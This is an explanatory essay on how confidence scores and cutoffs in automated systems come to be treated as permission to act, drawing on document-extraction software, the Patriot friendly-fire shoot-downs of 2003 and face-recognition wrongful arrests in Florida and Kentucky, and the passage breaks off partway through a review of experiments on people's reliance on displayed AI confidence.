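# How confidence thresholds and high-certainty indicators come to be treated as authorisation for automated actions

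## What separates a score, a cutoff and permission to act

Software that reads invoices, compares faces or looks for disease on X-rays gives each item a numerical score or a label. A confidence threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which the organisation running the software chooses to handle a case differently, such as by paying an invoice, alerting an officer or letting a scan skip its human reader. Authorisation is permission for a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the targets, actions and conditions it covers. A score is an estimate, and even a very high one doesn't give permission to act. In practice people easily confuse the two, because once a cutoff is built into working software, the action goes ahead whether a case cleared the cutoff or a person approved it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

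Police forces, immigration offices, armies, benefit agencies, lenders and hospitals have all had to decide what a high score allows them to do. More recently, companies that make AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have faced the same question. Some organisations openly adopted a rule that names the action and its limits. In others, staff came to treat a number in the software as the rule because the question was never quite settled.

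### Kinds of score

A calibrated probability is the easiest score to reason with. A set of scores is calibrated when, of all the cases given probability p, a share p turn out to be true. If a calibrated system gives 0.95 to its reading of the total on each of 1,000 invoices, about 950 readings are right and about 50 are wrong. The score can't help find the 50 because it is the same for all 1,000. Anyone who acts on every case at 0.95 has accepted about 50 errors per thousand, even if they haven't thought of it that way.

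To check calibration, someone has to collect past cases, group them by score and count how many in each group were right. The result holds only for similar cases. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding*, a short reference entry on the technique, lists poor calibration as the first limitation. It adds that a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers when inputs differ from its training data, and that a fixed cutoff can become unsuitable as the incoming cases change. Even well-calibrated scores may not distinguish between cases. A lender that knows 95 per cent of its customers repay could give every applicant a score of 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which applicants will default.

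A similarity score measures how close two items, such as two photographs of faces, are on the system's own scale. A score of 0.93 does not mean there is a 93 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person. How often a stranger scores that high depends on the system and, among other things, on how many faces the search covers. A risk rating ranks cases, so a case rated 8 out of 10 ranks above one rated 6, but converting either rating into a probability requires a table of past outcomes.

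Verbal labels are harder still to interpret. Mindee's *Confidence Score & Accuracy Boost* describes a service that extracts data from documents and rates each field Low, Medium, High or Certain. "Certain" appears in blue, with the description "Full confidence, human-level precision" and the suggested action "Safe for automation". Mindee describes the score behind the label as "not a simple probability". Several models read the same field, and a further model compares their answers and assigns the level. Agreement between models is decent evidence, but models can share a mistake. If all of them read a smudged 7 as a 1, the field could well be labelled "Certain". Mindee gives no error rate for any of the four levels, so customers have no figure to weigh against the consequences of an error. Labels like "Certain" and displays like "93% match" are high-certainty indicators, meaning that they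 present an output as nearly sure, whatever the underlying number means.

### How costs fix a cutoff

Given a calibrated probability, there is a standard way to choose the cutoff. Let p be the probability that acting is the right thing to do in a given case. Let C_wrong be the cost of acting when one should have held back, and C_miss the cost of holding back when one should have acted, and suppose that correct choices cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper on average when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

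p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

This is the two-option case of a general rule for classifiers, which is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

If a wrong action is 9 times as bad as a missed one, the cutoff is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.99. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases scored at 0.95, acting on all of them produces 50 wrong actions, and holding back produces 950 missed ones. If each missed action counts as 1 unit of harm, holding back does 950 units of harm. Acting does 50 × 9 = 450 units at 9 to 1, so acting is better. At 99 to 1 it does 50 × 99 = 4,950, so holding back is better. The decision changes because someone has judged wrong actions to be worse, while the model and its scores stay the same.

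| Cost of a wrong action against a missed one | Cutoff | Cheaper choice at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Act |
| 5 to 1 | 0.83 | Act |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | Act |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | No difference |
| 39 to 1 | 0.975 | Hold back |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | Hold back |

The table can also be read from right to left, because any cutoff implies a ratio of harms, even if nobody had one in mind. The scikit-learn guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that the machine-learning library's default cutoff of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". Its example is a credit dataset in which mistaking a bad borrower for a good one costs five times as much as the reverse. With those costs, a lender should lend only if the probability that the borrower is good is at least about 0.83. A programmer who keeps the default of 0.5 in effect treats the two mistakes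 as equally bad.

*Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, by Perello Nieto, sets out two assumptions behind the derivation. The first is that the probabilities are the true ones, though in practice people use estimates. The second is that the cost of an error depends only on its type, not on the individual case. Both can fail badly. Suppose cases scored 0.95 are right only 85 per cent of the time, and a wrong action costs nine times as much as needlessly holding back. Acting on 1,000 of these cases then costs 1,350, against 850 for holding back, so the policy that seemed safe is the more expensive one. The second assumption gives misreading the total on a £40 invoice the same cost as misreading it on a £400,000 invoice, because both are the same type of error.

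### Cutoffs that come with the product

A cutoff can be in force before anyone has considered how bad a wrong export would be compared with a needless manual check. Rossum sells software that reads documents such as invoices and passes the data to accounting software. When a customer switches on its "Confident" automation, every field gets a default cutoff of 0.975, and a document whose fields all clear it can be exported without human review. Rossum presents this as the cautious choice, allowing "very little, if any, automation by default", and customers can change the cutoff for a whole queue or a single field. By the formula, 0.975 is right for a firm that considers a wrong export 39 times as bad as a needless manual check. Some firms may hold that view, but a firm that simply leaves the setting alone has adopted the ratio without seeing it.

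Rossum calibrates its scores to the probability that a value is right, and concludes that automatically exported documents should have an error rate of 2.5 per cent at most. But the cutoff applies to each field, and a document with many fields can have a higher error rate than any one of them. If ten fields sit exactly at the 0.975 cutoff and err independently, the chance that all ten are right is 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 0.78, so about 22 documents in 100 would contain an error. This calculation is pessimistic, because most fields that pass will score above the cutoff and errors tend to cluster on bad scans. Rossum concedes that estimating accuracy correctly in every case is "still an unsolved problem", though it thinks its scores tend to be too low, and it tells customers to run tests on their own documents.

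Mindee's documentation goes further by using the language of approval. Fields marked High or Certain "can be automatically approved" and sent directly to the customer's business systems. Its suggested uses include processing data from identity documents for banks' checks on new customers. Approval used to be a clerk's decision, but here it describes a field on which models reached a given level of agreement. That may be harmless for a supplier's invoice, because the firm is risking its own money and can usually recover a mistaken payment. However, the Alan Turing Institute's examples of the same technique range from card payments to a self-driving car that changes lanes on its own when its confidence exceeds 98 per cent.

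### Who may act, and on what

The cost formula has no term for who may take the action, which targets it may touch, whether anyone can undo it, or who answers for it afterwards. The costs can account for reversibility, because an irreversible act does more damage when it is wrong, which raises C_wrong and the cutoff with it. This works only if whoever sets the costs counts harm to other people. But raising the cutoff doesn't settle whether the system is entitled to act. A bank's software might be 99.9 per cent sure that a customer wants to pay a particular bill, and the customer might even be pleased to find it paid, but the bank has no instruction to pay it and would still have none if the software were 99.99 per cent sure.

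The scope of an approval can also be forgotten. For example, the bank's managers might approve a cutoff for texting customers about odd-looking payments, and a year later a team might use the same cutoff to freeze accounts. The score and its accuracy would be unchanged, but nobody would have given permission to freeze accounts.

Acting on a cutoff can still be legitimate. A finance director can sign a policy under which the firm pays any invoice below £500 without review if every field scores above 0.975, with a monthly check on a sample. The director is entitled to authorise this class of payments in advance, the authorisation has limits, and there is a person to complain to. Other cutoffs gain authority through use. Such a cutoff starts out as a vendor's default or a way to sort the pile. Staff notice that results above it are usually right, their checks get shorter, and eventually they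 act on any result above it, although no one could say when that became the rule. The two situations feel much the same to the operator. The difference becomes clear when somebody asks who adopted the cutoff, for which actions, and who could withdraw it.

### From approval to veto

How much a person's presence adds depends on what happens when that person does nothing. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced the classic ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports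 afterwards. At level 10 it acts without any regard to the person.

A human can refuse an action at both level 5 and level 6, but at level 6 the system goes ahead if the human doesn't respond in time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine 600 and catches every error among those. The other 400 will contain about 20 wrong proposals and 380 right ones. If the system needs approval, none of the 400 goes ahead, which prevents the 20 wrong actions but loses the 380 useful ones. If the system acts unless vetoed, all 400 go ahead. For every proposal that nobody examines in time, a veto design therefore has the same result as acting on the cutoff alone. Whether that is sensible depends again on the ratio of harms. If a wrong action does 9 times as much harm as losing a useful one, the 20 wrong actions do 180 units of harm, less than the 380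 units lost by requiring approval. At 99 to 1, they do 1,980 units, far more than the 380.

A veto design is one kind of default-accept design. In default-accept designs, the system's proposal takes effect unless someone objects, or agreeing is easier than objecting. For example, a form that prompts for a written reason only when the user disagrees is default-accept, even though nothing happens until the user clicks.

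A single ladder of automation levels does not show which stages of a task are automated. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be automatic at one stage and manual at the next, so a person who controls only the last stage may be approving a conclusion the machine produced earlier.

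### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, has two modes of control. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the recollections of an Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s.

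On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base over Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the official inquiry, explains why the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query. Its criteria were "very broad" because they were based on missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query.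 The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them and had about one minute to respond. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

The crew's rules of engagement allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the inquiry found that they had complied. But the computer had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the inquiry faulted the rules as too weak to protect the aircraft after that error. When the scope of an authorisation depends on a classifier, broader classification criteria also broaden what the authorisation permits.

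Accounts differ on whether this was a veto design in operation. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, says Patriot was in automatic mode during the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of them Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. With a minute to decide and that training, the operators may have had little more control in semi-automatic mode than in automatic mode. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

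The next incident shows the veto design more clearly. By Hawley's account, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode and needed only a ready launcher to fire, it launched an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

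Responsibility for the two losses remained in dispute. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second case, saying he should have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, points to an earlier problem, a procurement process that delayed testing with real users until the design was too far along to change.

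### Why people do not object

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, which they call an error of omission. Default effects add to this bias because people tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing. A default-accept design combines the two, since doing nothing counts as consent whether the person trusts the system or is merely tired.

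Institutions contribute to this as well as individuals. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review of how the system's designers had provided for its operators, found unwarranted reliance on automation among Patriot crews. It also found that tests had repeatedly shown the system misclassifying targets, that operator training never covered this, and that drills rewarded routine over judgement. The job was close to impossible to do well. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

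Distrusting the machine does not guarantee a better outcome either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the comparable Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy had trained its crews to favour human judgement over the computer's output. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. According to *Machine Failing*, an engineer on the project had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to calculate it from successive readings during combat.

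### How the automatic mode gained its authority

Patriot's automatic mode also gained authority through use. It was adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles, where a missed missile could destroy a city and there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by accident. Under those conditions, firing unless someone objects makes sense. Patriot operated in crowded lower airspace, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, units were told not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and according to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

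There was eventually a written rule, with a sound reason behind it for ballistic missiles, but it came after the habit and was poorly suited to conditions in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. It observed that with so many friendly flights, even a very rare failure could lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft. The panel judged that the largely automatic protocol would have suited heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving operators more control.

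The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, acted sooner. After the second shoot-down it withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. A crew that saw a missile symbol on the screen could now only ask to fire. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask and get an answer, so Hawley considers that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop.

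## A 93 per cent face match and an arrest in Florida

The Patriot operators had about a minute to doubt what was on their screen, but police in Florida had more than eight months between receiving a face match and the arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who says he had never been to the town where the crime took place. Most public information about his case comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, and a New York law firm. The complaint gives only his side of a lawsuit against a city, a sheriff and two officers, so its claims are allegations, especially those about what the officers knew.

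### From a phone picture to a "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. She said no, he tried again, and he left after she called her mother. The next morning an officer viewed the surveillance footage and photographed the screen twice with his phone. The man's face in the photos was blurred, partly in shadow and turned at an angle.

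The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police, spoke to the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty. She had been too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. O'Connell searched booking photographs and the local sex-offender register without finding a suspect, and in late November he sent the images to neighbouring police agencies. Dillon's lawyers think O'Connell had better options. The man never ordered at the counter, so he had probably used an app or a website, which would have left an account or payment record. A regular customer might also have appeared in clearer footage from earlier visits. The lawyers allege that the police didn't ask for the records or the earlier footage.

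James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, received the images and ran them through a face recognition program. He could have stopped the process by rejecting them as too poor to search. American forensic guidance says that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes and may need more in poor conditions. The lawyers believe the images fell short of this and that Walters did not check. On 15 December he emailed O'Connell, who noted "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". As far as the lawyers know, Walters did not warn in the email that the result was only a lead, or say how many other candidates there were and what they scored. There is no sign that O'Connell asked for more information.

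It isn't clear which program produced the 93 per cent score. When Dillon sued in June 2026, Jacksonville Today (2026) reported that the search ran on a system operated by the sheriff of Pinellas County. That system, known as FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including booking photographs and driving-licence pictures. The original lawsuit named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the July version dropped him and does not name the program that produced the score. Without the name, nobody outside the case can look up how often that program gives two strangers a score of 93.

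### What the 93 measures

A face recognition program converts a picture of a face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares that template with every template in a database and gives each pair a similarity score, which some systems show as a percentage and others as a number between 0 and 1,000. An officer who read "930" would probably have asked what it meant, but "93%" looks as if it needs no explanation. Even an article sympathetic to Dillon, Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), reported that the software had concluded "with 93 percent confidence" that he was the suspect.

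The probability that two pictures with a given similarity score show the same person depends on how often strangers score that high, how many strangers the search covered, and how likely the culprit was to be in the database. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million different people, and the program's cutoff wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search for someone who isn't in the database will produce about 10 candidates, all innocent, and the chance that at least one stranger clears the cutoff is above 99.99 per cent. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, there will be about 11 candidates, and one picked at random has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being the right man.

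The size of the database matters a great deal. The figures in the table are for the same program and cutoff, on the assumption that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches and that his score always meets the cutoff when he is.

| People in the database | Innocent candidates per search | Share of all candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 33% |
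| 10 million | 10 | 5% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 1.3% |

The same program could therefore give the same score to a nearly certain identification and a very doubtful one. These calculations are rough and treat all candidates above the cutoff alike. With a good picture, the culprit will usually be near the top of the list, so the first name deserves more weight than the tenth. With a poor picture, he may be far down the list, and the false match rate may be much higher than one in a million. Some systems also return the nearest faces however weak the resemblance, so every search produces a suspect.

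### A line-up built around the match

O'Connell phoned Dillon on the afternoon he received the result. Dillon recalls him saying that he had the booking photograph and the video in front of him and was convinced. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, that he had only ever driven past the Jacksonville Beach exit, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell could have checked the footage for the scar, but the lawyers allege that he never did and that he left the call out of the case file.

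On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed photographs to the girl.

A witness's choice from the line-up does not independently confirm the face match, because the search can itself lead the witness to pick an innocent man. A face search selects people who look like the person in the picture, so an innocent man it returns will nearly always be a lookalike. Police then fill the other places in the line-up with people who resemble *him*, and they will tend to resemble the culprit less. A witness who remembers the culprit's face reasonably well and picks the closest match will choose the lookalike.

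Some made-up figures show how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if he doesn't especially resemble the culprit. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it would raise the 9 per cent chance from the earlier example to about 38 per cent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50 per cent of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the chance rises to only about 11 per cent, though the witness might say she was completely sure in both line-ups.

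The manager's choice could deserve more weight than that of a witness who saw a stranger once, because she had seen the man several times and might have known more about him than a single image shows. But this argument depends on the suspect being a regular customer, and Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, was very unlikely to be one. O'Connell had both of the manager's statements, which fitted the culprit but were hard to reconcile in Dillon's case.

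He also had the results of a licence-plate reader search he had requested for Dillon's two vehicles. Two days after the line-up, an analyst found no trace of either vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is weak evidence alone, since plate readers miss cars and people borrow cars. Unlike the line-up, though, it did not depend on what Dillon's face looked like.

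### The warrant and the arrest

Nobody worked on the file for the next six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutors, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. The prosecutors and the judge were the last people who could have stopped the arrest, and they relied on what O'Connell had written. His application repeated the line about a 93% match and added that the manager had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which reads as two independent identifications.

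According to Dillon's lawyers, O'Connell left out that:

- the suspect was a regular customer and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away;
- the plate search had found nothing;
- Dillon had denied everything and described his scar;
- the image was a poor one, taken from a screen;
- his own department's policy treated face matches as leads only.

They also say he gave the impression that the manager had witnessed the approach to the girl. They argue that if the judge had seen all of this, the application would have failed for lack of probable cause. American law requires probable cause for an arrest warrant, meaning reasonable grounds for believing that the person committed a crime.

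On the evening of 26 August, a deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home in front of his wife. Dillon protested that he hadn't left Fort Myers in two years. The deputy, who had a signed warrant and no obvious reason to question it, said he didn't know what to tell him because "it's all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He pleaded not guilty in October, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

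The defendants have said little in public. Before the lawsuit, the Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that it was "solely their decision" whether to proceed. The city later told the Phoenix, a news outlet, that it does not comment on pending litigation. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas sheriff's office said that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on one. The line-up gives O'Connell a possible defence, because he did not go to the judge with a face match alone. A witness with no apparent reason to lie had also sworn that Dillon was the man.

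### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered a case in which there had been no line-up. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, a newsletter article (Uniting Now, 2026), reports the allegations. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer settled on Osorio for reasons not given in the lawsuit. Osorio and the man at the bank allegedly looked very different, but Kilmer is said to have made no further checks. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

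Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That is the test for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from claims for damages unless existing law made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer immunity at this stage in a ruling of 6 November. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to think that the warrant would not have been issued had Kilmer "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

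That second point may matter more than the first in other cases. A judge asked to sign a warrant can weigh a face match only if the officer explains where it came from. A search that returned two men is much weaker evidence than it appears to be when the judge sees only one name.

The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it assumed that Osorio's allegations were true. Nobody has yet established what Kilmer did or whether he owes Osorio anything, and he can raise immunity again once there is evidence. Other courts may follow the district judge's decision but don't have to. The word "uncorroborated" also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a line-up built around a match corroborates it or mostly repeats it. A court that agreed with the whole ruling could find for O'Connell if it accepted the line-up as corroboration, or against him if it didn't.

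### A warning that never reached the judge

State v. Tolbert, an Ohio murder case, concerns the search of a home rather than an arrest. After a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police took video from a nearby shop that showed someone matching the suspect's description. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police sent the video to a state intelligence centre, which ran an image through Clearview AI, a service that searches photographs collected from the internet. The search returned pictures of several people, including Qeyeon Tolbert.

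Each page of the results carried a notice that they were investigative leads which police must verify independently, so the detective had received the warning that O'Connell apparently had not. But his application for a warrant to search Tolbert's home did not mention face recognition. He wrote that police had "received an identification" from the centre. The trial court suppressed the evidence from the search, so prosecutors could not use it, and the state appealed. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and other groups support Tolbert and ask the appeals court to uphold that decision. They filed the brief in April 2026, while the appeal was pending.

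Their argument applies an established test for misleading warrant applications. If an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, a court removes the false statements and asks whether what is left amounts to probable cause. Whether Tolbert is guilty is irrelevant to this test. The warrant could be invalid even if the match was correct, because the judge has to decide on the evidence available beforehand. Dillon's lawyers make a similar argument, but they object mostly to missing facts, which they would add to the application.

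Tolbert's lawyers could raise the issue only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search. According to the ACLU, police and prosecutors often don't disclose such searches. New Jersey's Supreme Court has since addressed disclosure in State v. Miles, another murder case. EPIC, a privacy group that took part in the case, reports that the court declined to set a fixed checklist but held that defendants should usually receive basic information about the search. Fan (2025) argues more generally in *Suspecting with Data* that lawyers have focused on whether such searches are constitutional and neglected rules of evidence, which could "counteract the mystique of machine infallibility".

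### The case for using matches as leads

Few police officers would defend what Dillon's lawyers describe, and there is a respectable case for face search that doesn't depend on it. O'Connell had a frightened child, a blurred picture and no suspect after the usual searches. A face search can reduce millions of possible people to a handful. If detectives then look for evidence that could rule each of them out, a wrong name can lead to nothing worse than a phone call and a records check. Under the cost formula from the previous section, a candidate with a 1-in-11 chance of being the culprit is worth checking whenever a needless check is less than a tenth as bad as overlooking him. That condition is easy to meet when the culprit is someone who tries to lure children away. An arrest on the same odds would be justified only if arresting an innocent person were less than a tenth as bad as leaving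 the culprit free. So the same score may justify a check but fall far short of justifying an arrest.

In People v. Reyes, a New York burglary case, a trial judge accepted this use, allowing police to use a face search to find admissible evidence even if the search result itself might not be admissible. *OK to Use Evidence Indirectly Obtained Using Facial Recognition Software*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the decision "quite right". A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) aims to balance privacy against the public-safety benefits.

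It is hard to say how often the approach goes wrong, because the known failures are a minimum and no one has a reliable total for the number of searches. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, counted fourteen known cases in the United States by April 2026, and Dillon's lawyers counted fifteen by July. The Washington Post obtained records of face recognition in more than 1,000 investigations from police in 15 states, so the known failures may be a small share of all searches. But the Post also found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, and people who don't know about a search can't report that it was wrong.

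### Why "lead only" did not hold

The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy from April 2022, well before the incident. It described results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the results. This nominally separated the score from the permission to act, but the policy did not define what counts as a determination. An officer could take the match, arrange a line-up, get a positive answer and believe he had complied. Dillon's lawyers accept that he could "reasonably conclude" this. The policy also did not cover image quality, what to tell a judge, who should review the application, or programs other than FACES.

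The caution also tended to get lost when a result passed from one office to another. Pinellas told its users that FACES was an investigative tool only, but by the time the Dillon result reached O'Connell it was apparently just a "93% match". In Cleveland the warning reached the detective but went no further. Each office could reasonably expect the next to investigate properly, and the Jacksonville Beach police could say that the decision to seek a warrant belonged to the prosecutors. None of them had the specific job of looking for reasons the match might be wrong.

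The score does not seem to have worked as a cutoff either. In March 2026 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson arrested for car theft after what its staff called an "85% match", followed by a line-up. According to the ACLU, he had been at work 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. In 2015 the same office arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a fifty-dollar drug sale after a search that returned a low-confidence result. An analyst nevertheless sent his photograph to detectives as the likely culprit, and later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Scores of 93 and 85 per cent and a low score all led to arrests, so a higher required score seems unlikely to have fixed the problem, and what police did with a name seems to have mattered more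 than its score.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man caught up in an investigation by Jacksonville sheriff's officers. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), published in a biometrics trade publication, attributes the failures in Jacksonville to police treating candidate matches as probable cause.

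Detroit, where police wrongly arrested at least three people after face searches, and Indiana both forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Such a rule would have stopped O'Connell where "lead only" did not, because it forbids exactly what he is accused of doing. The model policy from Kentucky's Justice and Public Safety Cabinet instead requires a minimum accuracy for face matches in every demographic group, judged by federal tests. Each police agency chooses the minimum by filling in a blank marked "[INSERT % HERE]". Accurate software is useful, but a detective can't use its test results to work out how likely one candidate from one search is to be the culprit.

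## Experiments on what people do when a machine states its confidence

The Jacksonville arrests followed both high and low scores, so it is hard to know whether the scores themselves influenced anyone. In an experiment, researchers can keep the task and the advice the same, show the machine's confidence to only some participants, and count how often each group takes the advice. The results are mixed. Most of these experiments also measure something narrower than what went wrong in Jacksonville, because they record whether people adopt a machine's answer, not whether they believe they are allowed to act on it.

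### High scores and acceptance

In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) paid 72 people recruited online to judge from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess about each of 40 people, then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants also saw a message showing how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. The AI was well calibrated, so the message was accurate.

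Participants who didn't see the message showing the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the message switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, but not when it was lower. The same pattern appeared in groups that couldn't see the AI's answer, so these participants handed over the decision based only on the confidence figure. But the message did not make final answers significantly more accurate.

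Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because the cases that were hard for people were also hard for the AI. If so, there may have been little to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right in 95 of 100 high-confidence cases, and a person's own guess already matches its answer in 85 of them. Of the 15 disagreements, the AI is right in perhaps 12. If seeing the score leads the person to switch in three more of these cases, they gain about two correct answers in a hundred. In low-confidence cases, the score encourages people to keep their own guess, which in this experiment was no better than the AI's. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, the study would probably have missed a gain of two in a hundred, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

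In a larger experiment with a choice closer to go or no-go, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, *Show me the evidence*) asked 208 people to imagine that they were releasing verdicts on whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents they could open. They then chose "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". They used the prediction 62.6 per cent of the time when its certainty was above 50 per cent, and 46.5 per cent of the time when it was below.

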